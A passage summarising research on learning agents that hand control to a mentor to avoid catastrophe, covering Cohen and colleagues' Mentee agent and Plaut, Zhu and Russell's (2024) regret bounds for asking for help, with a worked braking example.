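Cohen and his co-authors propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores on its own. It either acts on its current beliefs or hands control to a mentor, and it is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn a lot from the mentor's actions.

They proved that the probability of Mentee handing control to the mentor shrinks to zero and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor. Mentee starts with a finite amount to learn, so it can't keep expecting large amounts of new information forever. Once it has little left to learn from the mentor, it can accurately predict what the mentor's policy would achieve, and it won't choose a policy that it expects to do worse. The proof assumes that the mentor's true policy is among those Mentee considers possible and that rewards in the distant future count for little.

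In a simulated grid with hidden traps, the mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps. Over 20 runs, it earned more reward on average than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps.

A mentor has one advantage over a human blocker, which is that the mentor only has to avoid dangerous actions, while the blocker has to recognize them when the agent proposes them. A pilot who has never thought about some bizarre combination of controls may not realize that it is dangerous, but would never use it either. Cohen and colleagues prefer the blocker if the person can recognize danger reliably, because a blocker interferes less.

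Mentee isn't guaranteed to be safe overall. When it acts on its own beliefs, it may generalize badly from what it has seen and destroy itself. The theorem about its performance also compares the two policies starting from whatever state Mentee has reached, so it would hold even if Mentee were already in the river.

### When errors and questions both die out

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, set a standard that does count past disasters. At each time step t the agent observes an input x_t and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The payoff μ_t is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, if none has happened yet. The probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether is therefore the product of the payoffs, and the agent's regret is

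regret = (product of the mentor's payoffs) − (product of the agent's payoffs).

An agent can still cause a catastrophe when its average regret per step shrinks to zero, which is the usual standard in online learning. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 steps, each with a 1% chance of catastrophe. The average risk per step is only 0.01%, but the chance of surviving all the mistakes is 37%. If it makes 1,000 mistakes in a million steps, the average risk is ten times lower, yet the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues therefore require both the total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to shrink to zero as the number of steps grows.

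The agent never observes the payoffs, so it has to infer from earlier answers whether an action is safe. This requires an assumption that Plaut and his co-authors call local generalization. If π(x) is the mentor's action for input x, then for any two inputs x and x′

|μ_t(x, π(x)) − μ_t(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′).

Doing what the mentor would do in a similar situation is nearly as safe as doing what the mentor would do in this one. The agent doesn't need to know L.

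The first theorem shows that, in the worst case, an agent must either keep asking the mentor at a constant rate or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. This holds even with local generalization and even if the mentor never causes a catastrophe. If the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, earlier answers provide too little information about new inputs.

Their positive theorem requires the agent to know a class of policies that contains the mentor's, and the class must be simple enough to learn. Either of two conditions is sufficient:

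- The class has finite Littlestone dimension. Roughly, there is a limit to the number of mistakes that an adversary who picks the inputs can force on the best possible learner.
- The class has finite VC dimension, and the inputs are smooth. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class contains every possible pattern of answers. Inputs are smooth if the adversary can choose only the distribution they come from and can't concentrate it too heavily in any small region.

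Under either condition, their algorithm's total regret and its rate of asking both shrink to zero.

An agent can ask for help less and less often without taking risks, as a simple case shows. Suppose the mentor brakes whenever a wall is closer than some fixed distance unknown to the agent. If the mentor has braked at 20 metres and not at 30, the agent needs to ask only between those two distances, and each answer narrows the gap. If the distances are random and evenly spread, the chance that the t-th one falls in the gap is at most 2/t. The agent therefore asks fewer than 30 questions on average in the first million steps and never makes a mistake. An adversary who could choose the distances could place every one of them in the gap. The class of such braking rules has infinite Littlestone dimension but a VC dimension of 1, so it needs the condition on inputs.

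The mentor in this model answers immediately no matter how many agents ask, which Waymo's staff could not do during the power cut. The agent also learns to be only about as safe as its mentor. If the mentor crosses the slippery bridge every morning, a robot that learns to do the same has no regret, even though it will probably fall into the river within two weeks.
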